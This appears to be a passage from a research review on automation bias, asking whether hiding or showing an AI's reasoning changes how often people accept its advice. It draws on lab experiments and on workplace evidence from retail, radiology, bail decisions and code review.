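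An experiment with a simulated bread shop gave a similar result. *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, by Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues, analyzed 609 online participants, most of whom had an AI adviser. In each of 30 rounds, those with an adviser decided how many loaves to order, saw the AI's suggestion, and chose between the two numbers. People who knew nothing specific about the AI followed it 45.2% of the time, and those who read about the reasoning behind its design followed it 46.5% of the time. The rate was 39.9% for people who saw the steps of its calculation and 35.7% for people who received both kinds of information. Only the 35.7% rate differs clearly from 45.2%. Altintas and colleagues also call the drop to 39.9% significant, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

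The AI gave good advice. Only 52 of the 609 participants earned more than its advice would have earned them, and people would have earned about 10% more on average by following it every time. Greater transparency therefore led to underreliance. Altintas and colleagues suggest that people who saw the calculation came to believe they could do it better themselves. If so, they relied on the AI less because they were overconfident, not because of the effort of checking.

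Participants were also more willing to follow the AI when demand was erratic (48.3%) than when it was steady (37.5%). This made sense, because always following it would have raised earnings by 27% with erratic demand but only 3% with steady demand. Yet people who had faced erratic demand trusted the AI less afterwards, rating their trust at 3.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.8 among those who had faced steady demand. Stated trust in a machine can therefore be a misleading measure of whether people follow it.

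In an older set of experiments, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked about 3,800 people to estimate New York apartment prices with the help of a formula. The formula multiplied each of an apartment's features by a weight and added up the results. It used either two features or eight, and only some people saw the weights. Seeing a two-feature formula helped people predict its output, but they followed it no more closely when following it would have helped. When the formula made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, people who could see the weights were worse at correcting it, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

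This result doesn't fit well with the idea that opacity prevents people from finding errors. In the customs example, Dina caught fewer wrong codes after the rule disappeared from her screen, but in the apartment experiment, people caught fewer errors when they could see the formula's weights. This may be because a customs rule applies to the shipment being checked, while the weights describe how the formula treats apartments in general. A person studying the weights may not notice that a particular apartment has three bathrooms and one small bedroom.

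Other evidence suggests that people reject machines they don't understand. *Making Sense of Recommendations* (Yeomans, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compared a computer program with people at predicting which jokes somebody would find funny. The program did better than strangers, friends and family members, but people preferred to rely on human recommendations, partly because they thought they understood better how a person would choose a joke.

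In the joke experiment, people could choose another adviser, while in the bread shop and the forecasting task their only alternative was their own judgment. Someone who doubts an opaque program can ask a friend about jokes with no extra effort. Emil, the customs broker who distrusted his program, similarly went back to classifying shipments by hand. Opacity may therefore reduce acceptance when people have an alternative they understand and like, though nobody has tested this explanation by varying the alternative within one experiment.

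### Knowing little about AI

The same machine can be opaque to one user and fairly clear to another. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found that people who knew less about AI were more open to using it. They were also more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe at what it did. Higher opinions of its abilities or ethics did not explain their greater openness.

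Low AI literacy is related to opacity but distinct from it. Literacy is a user's general knowledge of the technology, and even an expert may be unable to follow a particular answer. Being open to using AI is also different from accepting its wrong recommendations. Still, the finding suggests another reason why hiding a machine's workings might raise acceptance, which is that people are harder to impress when they know how something works. This explanation has little to do with saving effort, and it would also account for the disappointing effect of simple algorithms.

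Romeo and Conti conclude from their review that explanations can reinforce misplaced trust when they are too technical, too demanding or too simple, especially among less experienced professionals with low AI literacy. These users could therefore be vulnerable to automation bias whether a system gives a poor explanation or none at all.

### Explanations of individual recommendations

An explanation can make people accept a machine's recommendations more often without improving their decisions. When there are two possible answers, the extra acceptances improve accuracy only if the machine is right in more than half of them. The machine can be right much less often in these cases than it is overall. People often agree with it on easy cases anyway, so an explanation can add acceptances only where they would otherwise have disagreed, and these may be the cases where they knew better.

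In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge the sentiment of reviews or answer questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, and did not improve accuracy compared with showing only how confident the AI was.

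In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues investigated why explanations might have this effect. In their 2025 experiment, 200 people judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. For 102 of them, the screen also showed how much each feature of the car had pushed the AI toward its answer. The original model was 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of its inputs so that it was right only half the time. Participants received no feedback.

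On average, people switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one 0.6 times in the 12 tasks, and from a right answer to the AI's wrong one 1.0 times. Only 38% of these switches were improvements, although the AI was right on half of the cars. Consulting the AI lowered people's accuracy by about 3 percentage points. These averages include both people who saw explanations and people who didn't.

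After the tasks, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI was and how much responsibility it bore for the outcome. Matschak and colleagues used these ratings in a statistical model of what led people to adopt wrong answers. In the model, perceived transparency has a direct coefficient of −0.255, meaning fewer harmful switches among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible. But people who found the AI more transparent also considered it more competent, and those who considered it more competent made more harmful switches. Multiplying the coefficients along this path gives 0.796 × 0.265 = 0.211. The path through responsibility gives 0.664 × 0.327 = 0.217. The total is

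−0.255 + 0.211 + 0.217 = 0.173

On balance, people who found the AI more transparent adopted more wrong answers. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations help people scrutinize an AI but also increase their trust in it and shift responsibility away from them.

The experiment supports this conclusion only weakly, because the researchers randomly assigned the explanations but not the ratings. People rated the AI afterward, so someone who had followed its advice several times may have justified doing so by calling the AI competent or holding it responsible. The apparent benefit of transparency also depends on a statistical adjustment to separate three correlated ratings. Without that adjustment, people who saw the AI as more transparent made slightly more harmful switches, with a correlation of 0.139.

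The explanations themselves had a small effect. Showing one raised perceived transparency by 0.192 in the model, which implies an effect on harmful switches of 0.192 × 0.173, or about 0.03. The simple correlation between seeing explanations and making harmful switches was 0.105, which could easily be due to chance in a sample of 200. The study offers a plausible account of how an explanation could shift responsibility to a machine, but it does not show that explanations caused more errors.

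### Reasons written by a language model

Language models can produce a fluent argument for almost any recommendation. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues tested what such arguments add to a bare recommendation. They had 228 people screen entries to an MIT innovation competition. Some worked alone, some saw whether the AI would pass or reject each entry, and some saw both the AI's recommendation and a written rationale.

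People followed the AI more when it gave a rationale, but their decisions were no better than those of people who saw only the recommendation. Both groups made better decisions than people without AI. Lane and colleagues found that agreement with the AI depended on how persuasive the rationale was and how consistent it was across the judging criteria, which suggests that people treated a coherent story as a sign of a correct judgment. Some evidence also indicated that rationales led people to reject more of the unusual entries with high potential.

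The result is evidence against the claim that people accept more recommendations from a machine that hides its reasons. But it is weak evidence about the effect of seeing how the model works, because a written rationale need not reflect how the model reached its recommendation. No participant could see the model's workings, though some received an argument for its recommendation. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues described in the previous section, a chatbot that argued for its answer also misled more people than one that simply stated it.

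Some people did scrutinize the rationales. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025), an earlier draft of the screening study, reports data on participants' mouse movements. When the AI rejected an entry on an objective criterion, people who engaged more deeply with the recommendation overrode it more often, especially if they had a rationale to read. A written rationale may help people who examine it but mislead those who only skim it. However, people may have looked longer at recommendations they already doubted, so the tracking data cannot show that closer reading caused the overrides.

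Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, showed people the text that a language model produces while working on a problem. They distinguish this text from an ordinary explanation because it is meant to improve the model's answer, and it may include doubts and changes of direction. In principle, it could show users where the model is unsure.

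The 752 online participants made hiring decisions about 40 invented candidates. They decided first without the AI, then saw its recommendation and decided again, earning 7.5 cents for each correct decision. One group saw only the words "AI is thinking" before the recommendation. Another watched one line of reasoning appear, and a third watched three lines of reasoning that all led to the same recommendation. The texts were edited versions of the model's original reasoning.

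For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI both had ratings of education and experience. For the other 20, participants also had a rating of personality fit, which mattered more to the right decision than either of the other ratings. Chen and colleagues told participants that the AI didn't have this rating, and designed the task so that the AI would be more accurate than people without it and less accurate than people with it.

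| | No reasoning shown | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final agreement with AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Final agreement with AI, participant knows more | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra rating, in points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

People in every group relied less on the AI once they knew more than it did, as they should have. But those who saw its reasoning adjusted less and gained less from their additional knowledge. Chen and colleagues conclude that seeing the AI's reasoning makes people use their own knowledge less.

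The smaller gain could come from a higher starting point or from later harm. Chen and colleagues report that visible reasoning modestly improved accuracy when participants and the AI had the same information, because the AI was then the better judge. This left the group less room to improve, so part of the gap in the last row reflects that early benefit. The agreement figures do not separate right advice from wrong advice, and they include cases in which the participant would have made the same decision alone. The clearest result is that people agreed with the AI about 4 points more often even when they knew it lacked the most important piece of information.

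Saving effort probably does not explain this, since participants, like those of Jones and colleagues, already had their own answers. They also did not need the reasoning to replace their own thinking, because the recommendation alone could have done that. Three lines of reasoning persuaded people no more than one, which suggests that they responded more to the presence of reasoning than to its amount. A cognitive miser might well respond this way, but so might anyone who assumes that an adviser who gives reasons is better than one who does not.

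### Working hard to justify the machine

People can also think hard about a recommendation and still accept it for no good reason. Di Prisco and Dello Russo, in *Sensemaking and AI* (2026), studied this with puzzles in which participants completed number sequences. The first two had easy solutions in which the numbers kept rising. The third could be solved the same way, but the researchers told half of the participants that their answer was wrong, whatever they had written. For the fourth puzzle, some participants could click to see a suggestion from an AI that had supposedly been right 70% of the time. The suggestion began 4, 12, 40, 28, which broke the pattern of rising numbers, and it came without an explanation.

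In the first study, 93 people looked at the suggestion. The researchers divided them according to whether they accepted it and whether they had made sense of it or tried to:

| Response | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Rejected it at once | 31 |
| Tried to explain it, failed, and rejected it | 35 |
| Accepted it without being able to explain it | 24 |
| Explained it and accepted it | 3 |

Being told they were wrong roughly tripled people's odds of blindly accepting the suggestion, though the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.1). It also made them less likely to reject the suggestion at once and more likely to think hard about it, trying to explain it before they rejected it.

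The study varied people's confidence in their own approach, but every suggestion was opaque, so it can't show whether opacity caused these results. The overall acceptance rate of 29% leaves out 39 participants who chose not to look at the suggestion. If they are counted as rejecting it, the rate falls to about 20%.

Blind acceptance may have been a sensible choice for some participants. The researchers had announced that a right answer would earn only half the bonus if the participant couldn't explain it. Accepting an unexplained suggestion from an AI that is right 70% of the time would therefore earn an average of 0.7 × 0.5, or 35% of the full bonus. Participants who gave and explained their own answer would average less than that only if their chance of being right was below 35%. Someone who had just seen the same approach fail could reasonably have estimated their chance to be that low.

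In the second study, fifty students thought aloud while solving the puzzles, this time with the suggestion always on the screen. Eleven accepted it, six of them without finding an explanation. Only one of these six accepted it immediately. The other five first searched for a pattern that would justify it. One of them recalled becoming "obsessed with finding the pattern by looking at the solution".

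In what Di Prisco and Dello Russo call "problematization pivoting", the person stops trying to solve the puzzle and starts trying to work out why the AI's answer is right. This occurred in seven of the eleven acceptances, including some in which the person did find an explanation. Students who had been told their previous answer was wrong spent an average of 106 seconds trying to explain the suggestion, compared with 41 seconds for the others.

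The simple miser account does not predict this, because these students thought about the suggestion for longer than they needed to continue the obvious pattern. In the first study, people who accepted the suggestion also tended to take longer over the puzzle than people who rejected it (a correlation of 0.24). The quickest response was to dismiss the suggestion and rely on the familiar pattern, which already supplied an answer, so the account can explain the immediate rejections better than the acceptances.

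Neither of these studies measured overreliance, because the strange sequence did have a possible pattern behind it and so counted as a valid answer. The third study added a suggestion with no pattern at all. Its 163 participants were all told that they had got the third puzzle wrong, and then saw either no suggestion or one of three kinds:

| Suggestion | Right answers | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
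| None | 89.7% | 75 |
| Fits the familiar pattern | 90% | 88 |
| Valid but unfamiliar pattern | 100% | 107 |
| No valid pattern | 65% | 118 |

The suggestion without a pattern lowered accuracy by about 25 points, even though people who saw it spent the most time on the puzzle. They may have spent the extra time looking for a pattern that did not exist. Di Prisco and Dello Russo also report that wrong suggestions produced more blind acceptance than other kinds, but the evidence for this is weaker because the difference was statistically significant only after they adjusted for participants' characteristics.

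The third study also included the Cognitive Reflection Test. People with higher scores gave more right answers, but their scores barely correlated with whether they accepted the suggestion (0.09). Trust in AI correlated slightly more strongly with acceptance (0.15). The acceptance measure counts both good and bad suggestions, so reflective people could have rejected more bad ones and accepted more good ones without changing the total. Even so, the result does not support the idea that people who score as misers accept more suggestions overall.

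### Choosing not to see the reasons

Unlike the experiments so far, *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) let participants choose how much of the AI's reasoning to see. They acted as loan officers, using the AI's predictions of who would default to decide whether to approve real $10,000 loans from a private American lender. The AI's explanations could reveal that it penalized borrowers who were women or not white. Participants who saw this were more likely to override the recommendation that would have made the most profit.

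When participants earned a bonus for loans that borrowers repaid, they still wanted the predictions but avoided the explanations. Chan interprets this as willful ignorance, because people could profit from a discriminatory prediction more comfortably if they did not know how the AI had made it. The avoidance faded when the explanations appeared as purely financial information or left out the borrowers' demographics. Participants therefore cared about what the explanation might reveal, since a dislike of reading would have applied to every version.

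This complicates comparisons between people who see a machine's reasoning and people who don't. If a bank's records showed that loan officers who never opened the explanations approved more of the AI's recommendations, the lack of explanations wouldn't necessarily be the cause. Officers who already intended to follow the AI may have left the explanations closed to keep a clear conscience. Random assignment avoids this problem, but it also keeps researchers from observing this behavior, because people who are shown an explanation can't easily choose not to see it.

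A second experiment by Chan found a different reason why people pass up explanations. Participants undervalued explanations even when these complemented their private information and made their decisions more accurate. Chan attributes this to a failure to think through what they would do in each possible case. Suppose a loan officer knows that an applicant has just lost her job. If an explanation shows that the AI has already taken this into account, the officer should not adjust its prediction. If the AI has not, the officer should expect a higher risk of default than it predicts. The explanation is valuable because it tells the officer which case applies, but an officer who doesn't imagine both cases will see little reason to ask for it.

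This officer may be willing to make an effort. In terms of the customs example, she has underestimated the benefit of checking rather than overestimated the effort it takes. She behaves like a cognitive miser, but the remedy is different, because making the explanation quicker to read wouldn't show her why she needs it.

### Can miserliness explain results in both directions?

The table compares experiments in which some people saw more than others, and includes the quality of the advice.

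| Experiment | What some people saw in addition | Effect on acceptance | Quality of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haubitz and colleagues, spare parts | The simple method | Fell | Optimal every time |
| Altintas and colleagues, bread orders | The design and the steps of the calculation | Fell from 45% to 36% | Earned more than most participants |
| Lane and colleagues, innovation contest | A written rationale | Rose | Better than working alone |
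| Chen and colleagues, same information | Extensive reasoning | Rose from 89% to 91% | More accurate than participants alone |
| Chen and colleagues, participant knows more | Extensive reasoning | Rose from 77% to 82% | Less accurate than participants alone |
| Matschak and colleagues, car prices | The influence of each feature | No clear change in harmful switches | Right half the time |

The results in the table don't support the miser account, because a defender could explain every row and could have explained the opposite results just as well. If people accept more recommendations when the reasoning is hidden, the defender can say that checking has become too much work. If people accept more when the reasoning is visible, the defender can say that they use it as a shortcut, taking it as a sign that someone has already done the thinking. If visible reasoning makes no difference, the defender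 can say that people didn't bother to read it.

This version of the account can fairly be called unfalsifiable, but a narrower version can be tested. Before an experiment, researchers would have to measure how much work it takes to find an error with each display, for example by paying a separate group to look for errors and timing them. The narrower account then predicts that people should accept fewer wrong answers when a display makes errors easier to find, and that any other display should raise acceptance only if it leads people to examine the case less.

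The maze experiments of Vasconcelos and colleagues fit the first prediction fairly well, since highlighting a path reduced overreliance where it saved people the most checking. The apartment experiments are harder to reconcile with it. The visible weights may have made errors harder to find by overloading people with numbers, but nobody measured that difficulty beforehand. Haubitz and colleagues' result with a complex algorithm is also hard to reconcile, because describing the algorithm led people to give its advice more weight without giving them an obvious way to save effort.

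The students who tried to justify the AI's sequence are the most direct evidence against the narrow account. They accepted the suggestion after more examination, though they examined the wrong thing. Stanovich's wider definition of miserliness can cover them because it includes misdirected thinking. But under that definition, time and effort no longer distinguish misers from other people. The account would need some other prediction, for instance that these students would give up the suggestion if asked to solve the puzzle afresh with it hidden.

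The narrow version can be tested and explains why people skip checks that take a lot of work, but it doesn't explain the long search for a justification or the avoidance of unwelcome explanations. The wide version explains the search but predicts little. It seems better to keep the narrow version and accept that people also defer to machines because they are impressed, doubt themselves, or would rather not know.

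Opacity has no single effect on acceptance in these experiments. People tend to accept a machine's advice more when a simple method is hidden, but also when a persuasive argument is added, even though the argument makes the machine seem less opaque. Few of the experiments measured separately how often people followed right and wrong advice, so they provide better evidence about acceptance than about automation bias. Showing the reasoning also had a modest effect compared with other changes. In the hiring experiment, it raised agreement by at most about 4 points, while giving people information that they knew the AI lacked lowered agreement by 9 to 11.

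## Studies of people using machine advice at work

Participants in laboratory experiments usually use an unfamiliar machine once, for a short time. Employees know their field, use the same software for months, and hear what their colleagues think of it. Studying employees gives a more realistic picture, but researchers have less control because a company rarely changes one thing at a time.

### Opaque advice at a fashion company

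Tapestry, the company behind the Coach and Kate Spade brands, employs allocators who decide how many of each product to send to each store. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment in which these allocators used two different models. Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* describes how the models worked.

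For half of the decisions, the advice came from a weighted average of sales in the previous three weeks. Suppose a store sold 10, 12 and then 20 of a handbag, and the model gives these weeks weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 (the numbers are invented). The result is

0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 12 + 0.5 × 20 = 15.6

or about 16 bags. An allocator can follow this calculation and see that last week's jump in sales accounts for most of it. For the other half of the decisions, the advice came from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of data along with information such as promotions and holidays. It relied on patterns in the data, so allocators had no rule to trace.

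When allocators felt very uncertain about demand, they accepted more recommendations from the opaque model than from the readable one, and their decisions turned out better. Even where the two models performed about equally well, overruling the readable model caused stores to run out of stock more often, sell fewer items and earn less revenue.

To find out why, DeStefano and colleagues conducted 31 interviews with 14 employees: ten allocators, two managers and two of the developers. They concluded that allocators engaged in "overconfident troubleshooting" of the readable model. When it produced a surprising number, they looked for the cause, made up a story connecting the inputs to the output, and overruled the model because of it. In the handbag example, an allocator might decide that the 20 sales were a fluke and send only 12 bags. That would sometimes be right, but such stories are easy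 to invent when a formula has only three inputs, and the allocators understood the process less well than they believed.

The second explanation is social. The allocators knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the opaque model, and trusted it partly for that reason. DeStefano and colleagues call this "social proofing the algorithm". They think it explains why allocators accepted the model only when combined with the first explanation, that allocators could not examine and criticise the model's reasoning.

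The experiment is some of the best workplace evidence that opacity can raise acceptance. Its result is consistent with the simulated bread shop study, where people followed good advice less often after seeing how the AI calculated it. It provides much less support for the idea that people accept opaque advice to save effort. Both models' recommendations conflicted with the allocators' initial judgments, so accepting one meant giving up an answer they already had. An allocator who wanted to avoid thinking could have kept her own number. She might still have found it tiring to justify that number when she couldn't examine the model's reasoning, but showing this would require a record of how much checking she did with each model.

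The experiment also does not show that opacity led to errors. Allocators who accepted more recommendations did better, so most of the additional ones they accepted were presumably good. Allocators relied too little on the readable model, much as Dina's checks reject correct codes in the customs example. A test of automation bias would need to look separately at cases where the opaque model was wrong. The allocators would probably have noticed if it had started sending winter coats to Florida in June. A more ordinary mistake, such as counting one holiday twice, would have been harder to detect without seeing how the model arrived at its number.

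### What else differed between the two models

Tapestry's models differed in the involvement of colleagues as well as in opacity. If allocators had believed that an outside vendor built the opaque model without consulting anyone, they might have accepted its advice less often than the simple average's. Peer involvement is half of DeStefano and colleagues' explanation, so a company can't expect the same result just by hiding how its software works.

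The models also used different information. An allocator who knows that a promotion starts on Monday has a good reason to overrule an average of the last three weeks' sales, and would have the same reason if the formula were hidden. She has less reason to overrule a model that already includes promotions. Choosing two models with similar overall accuracy does not remove this problem, because they can still make their mistakes in different weeks. The readable model's worst mistakes would tend to come around promotions and holidays, when allocators have information it lacks. The fall in sales suggests that their corrections did harm overall, though some may have been sensible.

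*Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices* (Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi, 2026) reports an experiment with clients of a leading French robo-advisor, a service that recommends investments automatically. The service gives each client a risk score and a matching portfolio. The researchers kept the model the same and changed only what clients saw. Some clients were randomly assigned to see graphs of what had determined their score, while the others saw the usual screen with no explanation. The explanations did not produce the increase in adherence that much of the literature predicts.

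This result counts against the belief that people need an explanation before they accept a recommendation, but it doesn't show that hiding the reasons raises acceptance. An average near zero could also combine opposite reactions, as with Dina and Emil. The clients were also deciding about their own savings, where the right answer depends partly on taste. Someone who wants to take more risk can reject a correctly calculated score without making a mistake, which is not true of an allocator whose store runs out of handbags.

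### Radiologists and three opaque tools

The opacity of AI tools initially made radiologists at a large teaching hospital in the United States less certain. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina spent ten months and more than 500 hours observing work there, beginning in January 2019. They studied 40 radiologists and took notes on more than 1,000 diagnoses. The radiologists worked in three departments, each with its own AI tool: one for lung cancer on CT scans, one for breast cancer on mammograms, and one for estimating children's bone age from x-rays. All three tools used neural networks, came with impressive performance figures, and gave no reasons for their results.

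In all three departments, radiologists formed their own opinion before clicking to see the machine's. The observers could therefore see whether radiologists changed their minds, which most workplace records don't show.

The lung cancer tool drew circles around suspected nodules, small growths that may be malignant. Its marks usually differed from the radiologist's findings. It often missed a nodule that the radiologist had found, and even more often it marked a spot that the radiologist had not. The radiologists then went back to the scan, zoomed in on the spot, scrolled through the neighboring slices to see whether it was just a blood vessel, changed the contrast, and looked at the patient's earlier scans. One radiologist who found three unexpected circles accepted two and rejected the third. Another recognized two circled spots as bits of bone and quickly dismissed them.

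Lebovitz and colleagues call the radiologists' checks "AI interrogation practices", though the radiologists were examining the scan rather than the tool. They never learned why the tool had circled a particular area, but they could decide whether it contained a nodule without knowing this. They finished more confident in their diagnosis, even when they overruled the tool.

Radiologists in the other two departments also struggled to understand why the machine's results differed from their own judgments, but did not investigate in this way. Lebovitz and colleagues describe them as mostly ignoring the machine's results and occasionally accepting them without much reflection. Similarly opaque tools in the same hospital therefore led to careful checking, quick dismissal and occasional unexamined acceptance, so opacity alone didn't determine how radiologists responded.

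Lebovitz and colleagues point to the images as a possible reason for the difference between departments. A CT scan consists of many thin slices that radiologists can view from several angles and at different contrasts, so they have a lot to examine when the machine's result differs from their own. Mammograms and x-rays give them less to examine. Seniority and general attitudes to AI do not explain the difference, because senior and junior radiologists used the tools similarly and attitudes were much the same across departments.

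That fits the idea that opacity matters when it makes an answer hard to check. A radiologist can check a circle on a scan by looking at the spot it marks, but one who doubts an estimate of bone age can do little except make the estimate again. The stakes are a less convincing explanation. Missing lung cancer is worse than misjudging a child's bone age by a few months, but missing breast cancer is also very serious, and the breast radiologists didn't engage with their tool either. With only three departments, though, any other difference between them could be responsible.

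The miser account does not easily explain the chest radiologists, who were short of time but still did extra work whenever the tool disagreed with them. One said it was "worth the extra time". The account better explains the other two departments, though perhaps not in the expected way, because a radiologist who has already reached a diagnosis can save effort just as easily by ignoring the machine as by agreeing with it. Miserliness can therefore lead people to rely too little on machine advice when they have to form their own opinion first.

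Being responsible for the diagnosis may also have kept the radiologists from deferring to the machine. One of them asked how anybody could trust it that much when the doctor was still responsible. But people may take more care, and talk more about responsibility, when a researcher is watching them. Observation also can't establish how often the final diagnoses were right, so a result accepted without reflection may have been a mistake or a correct answer that saved time.

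### What bail records can show

Fieldwork covers a few dozen people, whereas courts and companies have records of many thousands of machine recommendations. Bail decisions are among the most studied. A judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In some American courts, an algorithm estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a hearing or commit a crime before trial, and the judge can follow or override its recommendation.

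Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

To illustrate random overrides with invented numbers, suppose the algorithm recommends releasing 100 defendants, 20 of whom would miss court or commit a crime. A judge overrides it and detains 10 of the 100. If she chooses no better than at random, she will on average detain 2 of the 20, along with 8 people who would have caused no trouble. Detaining the 10 defendants with the highest risk scores might have included 5 of the 20, preventing more crimes and missed hearings while jailing the same number of people.

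Nobody can observe what the 10 detained defendants would have done, so the court's records cover only the 90 who went home. If the judge chose whom to detain at random, about 18 of those 90 will get into trouble, or 20%. If she detained 5 of the 20 who would have gotten into trouble, only 15 of the 90 will, or about 17%. Researchers can therefore see her skill in the record of the people she released, but only if they know that the rate would have been 20% had she released everyone.

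Where a court assigns cases to judges roughly at random, each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. Researchers can therefore use the behavior of defendants released by lenient judges to help estimate how those detained by stricter judges would have behaved if released. Angelova and colleagues developed new statistical methods for comparing judges with an algorithm when researchers can observe only some of the outcomes.

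The result suggests that most of these judges relied on the algorithm too little, or at least at the wrong times, much like Ben in the first section when he rejected recommendations at random. This interpretation is uncertain because a judge may care about more than misconduct. She might release a single parent despite a high risk score because she considers the risk worth taking. That override would count against her accuracy even if she knew exactly how risky the release was.

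Angelova and colleagues also found suggestive evidence that the better judges were more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked and less likely to overreact to highly salient events. Requiring every judge to follow the algorithm would improve most judges' decisions, but would also lose what the best judges add.

### Why overreliance is harder to find in records

Overrides can be identified from records because the decision differs from the recommendation, but overreliance looks the same as ordinary agreement. If an algorithm recommends releasing a defendant who has threatened a witness, and the judge releases him, she may have read about the threat and gone along with the algorithm anyway, or never opened the file because the score was low. She may also have thought the threat was empty and would have released him without the algorithm. The entry in the court's database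 would be the same in all three cases, even if the defendant later attacked the witness.

This makes the published record somewhat lopsided. Researchers can count bad overrides and estimate the harm they do, but wrong recommendations that people accepted are hard to separate from the much larger number of correct ones. Automation bias may therefore be common even in a courtroom where overrides are found to do harm. The same judge might reject sound recommendations after a notorious crime and accept unsound ones when busy.

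Courts could record each judge's provisional decision before showing the score, as the radiologists' workflow effectively did. Where courts don't do this, researchers can compare decisions made with and without the algorithm.

Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) examines Kentucky, where a 2011 law made risk assessment a mandatory part of the bail decision. Using data on more than a million criminal cases, Stevenson found that the law significantly changed how judges set bail but increased pretrial release only slightly. The changes faded as judges returned to their previous habits.

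Kentucky's judges were evidently able to resist a machine's advice, even when the law required them to consider it. Comparing the judges before and after the law gives only an average effect, and other things may have changed in Kentucky during the same years. But unlike a count of overrides, this comparison includes a baseline from before the law.

### When habit is the easier answer

Managers at the clothing chain Zara also went back to their old habits. According to IESE, a Spanish business school, Zara tested software that recommended price cuts for its clearance sales. In the pilot, managers who followed the recommendations raised revenue from these sales by almost 6%, so Zara introduced the software across its stores and franchises. Managers then began ignoring the recommendations, sometimes more than half of them. They cut prices when the software recommended no change, or cut them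 by more than it recommended.

Managers who more often departed from the recommendations earned less revenue. This doesn't prove that ignoring the software lost money, because unpopular clothes would both reduce a store's revenue and give its manager more reason to cut prices aggressively. But the pilot result makes it more plausible that it did.

IESE Insight, the school's publication, attributes the managers' behavior partly to a reluctance to change. They were used to concentrating on inventory, so they tended to ignore software with a different focus. The publication also mentions earlier research in which managers at a consumer electronics firm overrode their system's recommendations more than 80% of the time.

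These cases suggest a qualification to the miser account, which usually treats the machine's recommendation as the answer that takes the least effort. For the online workers in most experiments, it probably is. But an experienced manager can apply a rule of thumb she has used for years, such as cutting the price of anything piling up in the stockroom, with almost no thought. Following the software may take more thought, because she has to suppress her first reaction and perhaps justify an unfamiliar price to her staff, so a cognitive miser in her position would reject the machine's advice.

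The cognitive miserliness account predicts different behavior from experts than from novices. If experts are trying to save effort, they should follow the machine more on unfamiliar products, for which they have no habit, and less on products they have handled for years. Good judgment would produce some of the same pattern, since managers know more about familiar products, so a test would have to use products for which their old rule of thumb is known to work badly.

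*IESE Insight* recommends that software explain the logic behind its recommendations, especially when they depart from an established rule of thumb. Managers at Tapestry, however, got better results from a model whose logic their staff couldn't follow. These lessons may conflict less than they seem to. A manager who reads "this item will still sell at full price next week" learns why her usual rule doesn't apply, whereas if she is shown a formula, she can look for faults in it. But nobody tested different explanations at Zara, so *IESE Insight*'s recommendation is a reasonable guess.

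### Code review after AI coding tools

Software companies provide some of the best recent records of how people check a machine's work. Developers propose changes to a program in a pull request, which colleagues can inspect before merging it into the shared code. The system logs who reviewed each request, when, and whether they commented. As AI tools write more of the code, researchers can use these logs to see whether human checking keeps up.

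*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company nearly reached this goal in the tenth month. By the end of the study, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

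Over the same period, the share of pull requests with a human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Each reviewer handled about twice as many requests as before, and a growing share of human reviews were approvals without a comment.

If the number of pull requests doubled, people reviewed about half as many again as before, even though the share they reviewed fell. For every 100 requests at the start there were 200 at the end, and the number with a human review rose from 89 to 136. The lower share therefore doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers had become lazy. With more requests and limited hours, it was harder to spare time for a careful check. Reviewers may have responded sensibly by skimming or skipping the safest changes, but we can't tell from these figures whether they did that or cut back on the changes that were most tiring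 to read.

An approval without a comment doesn't show whether the reviewer read the code. Knowing how long the reviewer spent on the page, or whether they caught planted errors, would help a little, but an ordinary review log includes neither.

He and colleagues found no increase in the rate at which developers had to undo merged changes or fix them afterwards, which is some evidence that people weren't letting many more serious errors through. But with twice as many changes, the same rate means about twice as many reversals in total. The rate also excludes problems that developers haven't noticed, and a security flaw can go unnoticed for years. The automated reviewers may have caught errors that people used to catch, in which case less human review would do little harm.

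Heavy use of automated reviewers creates a second opportunity for automation bias. A person who sees that a program has examined the code and raised no objection may not look for problems, and missing one for that reason is an omission error. Bots produced about 38% of the review entries in this company's records, so a manager who only counted reviews might not notice that people were checking a smaller share of the code.

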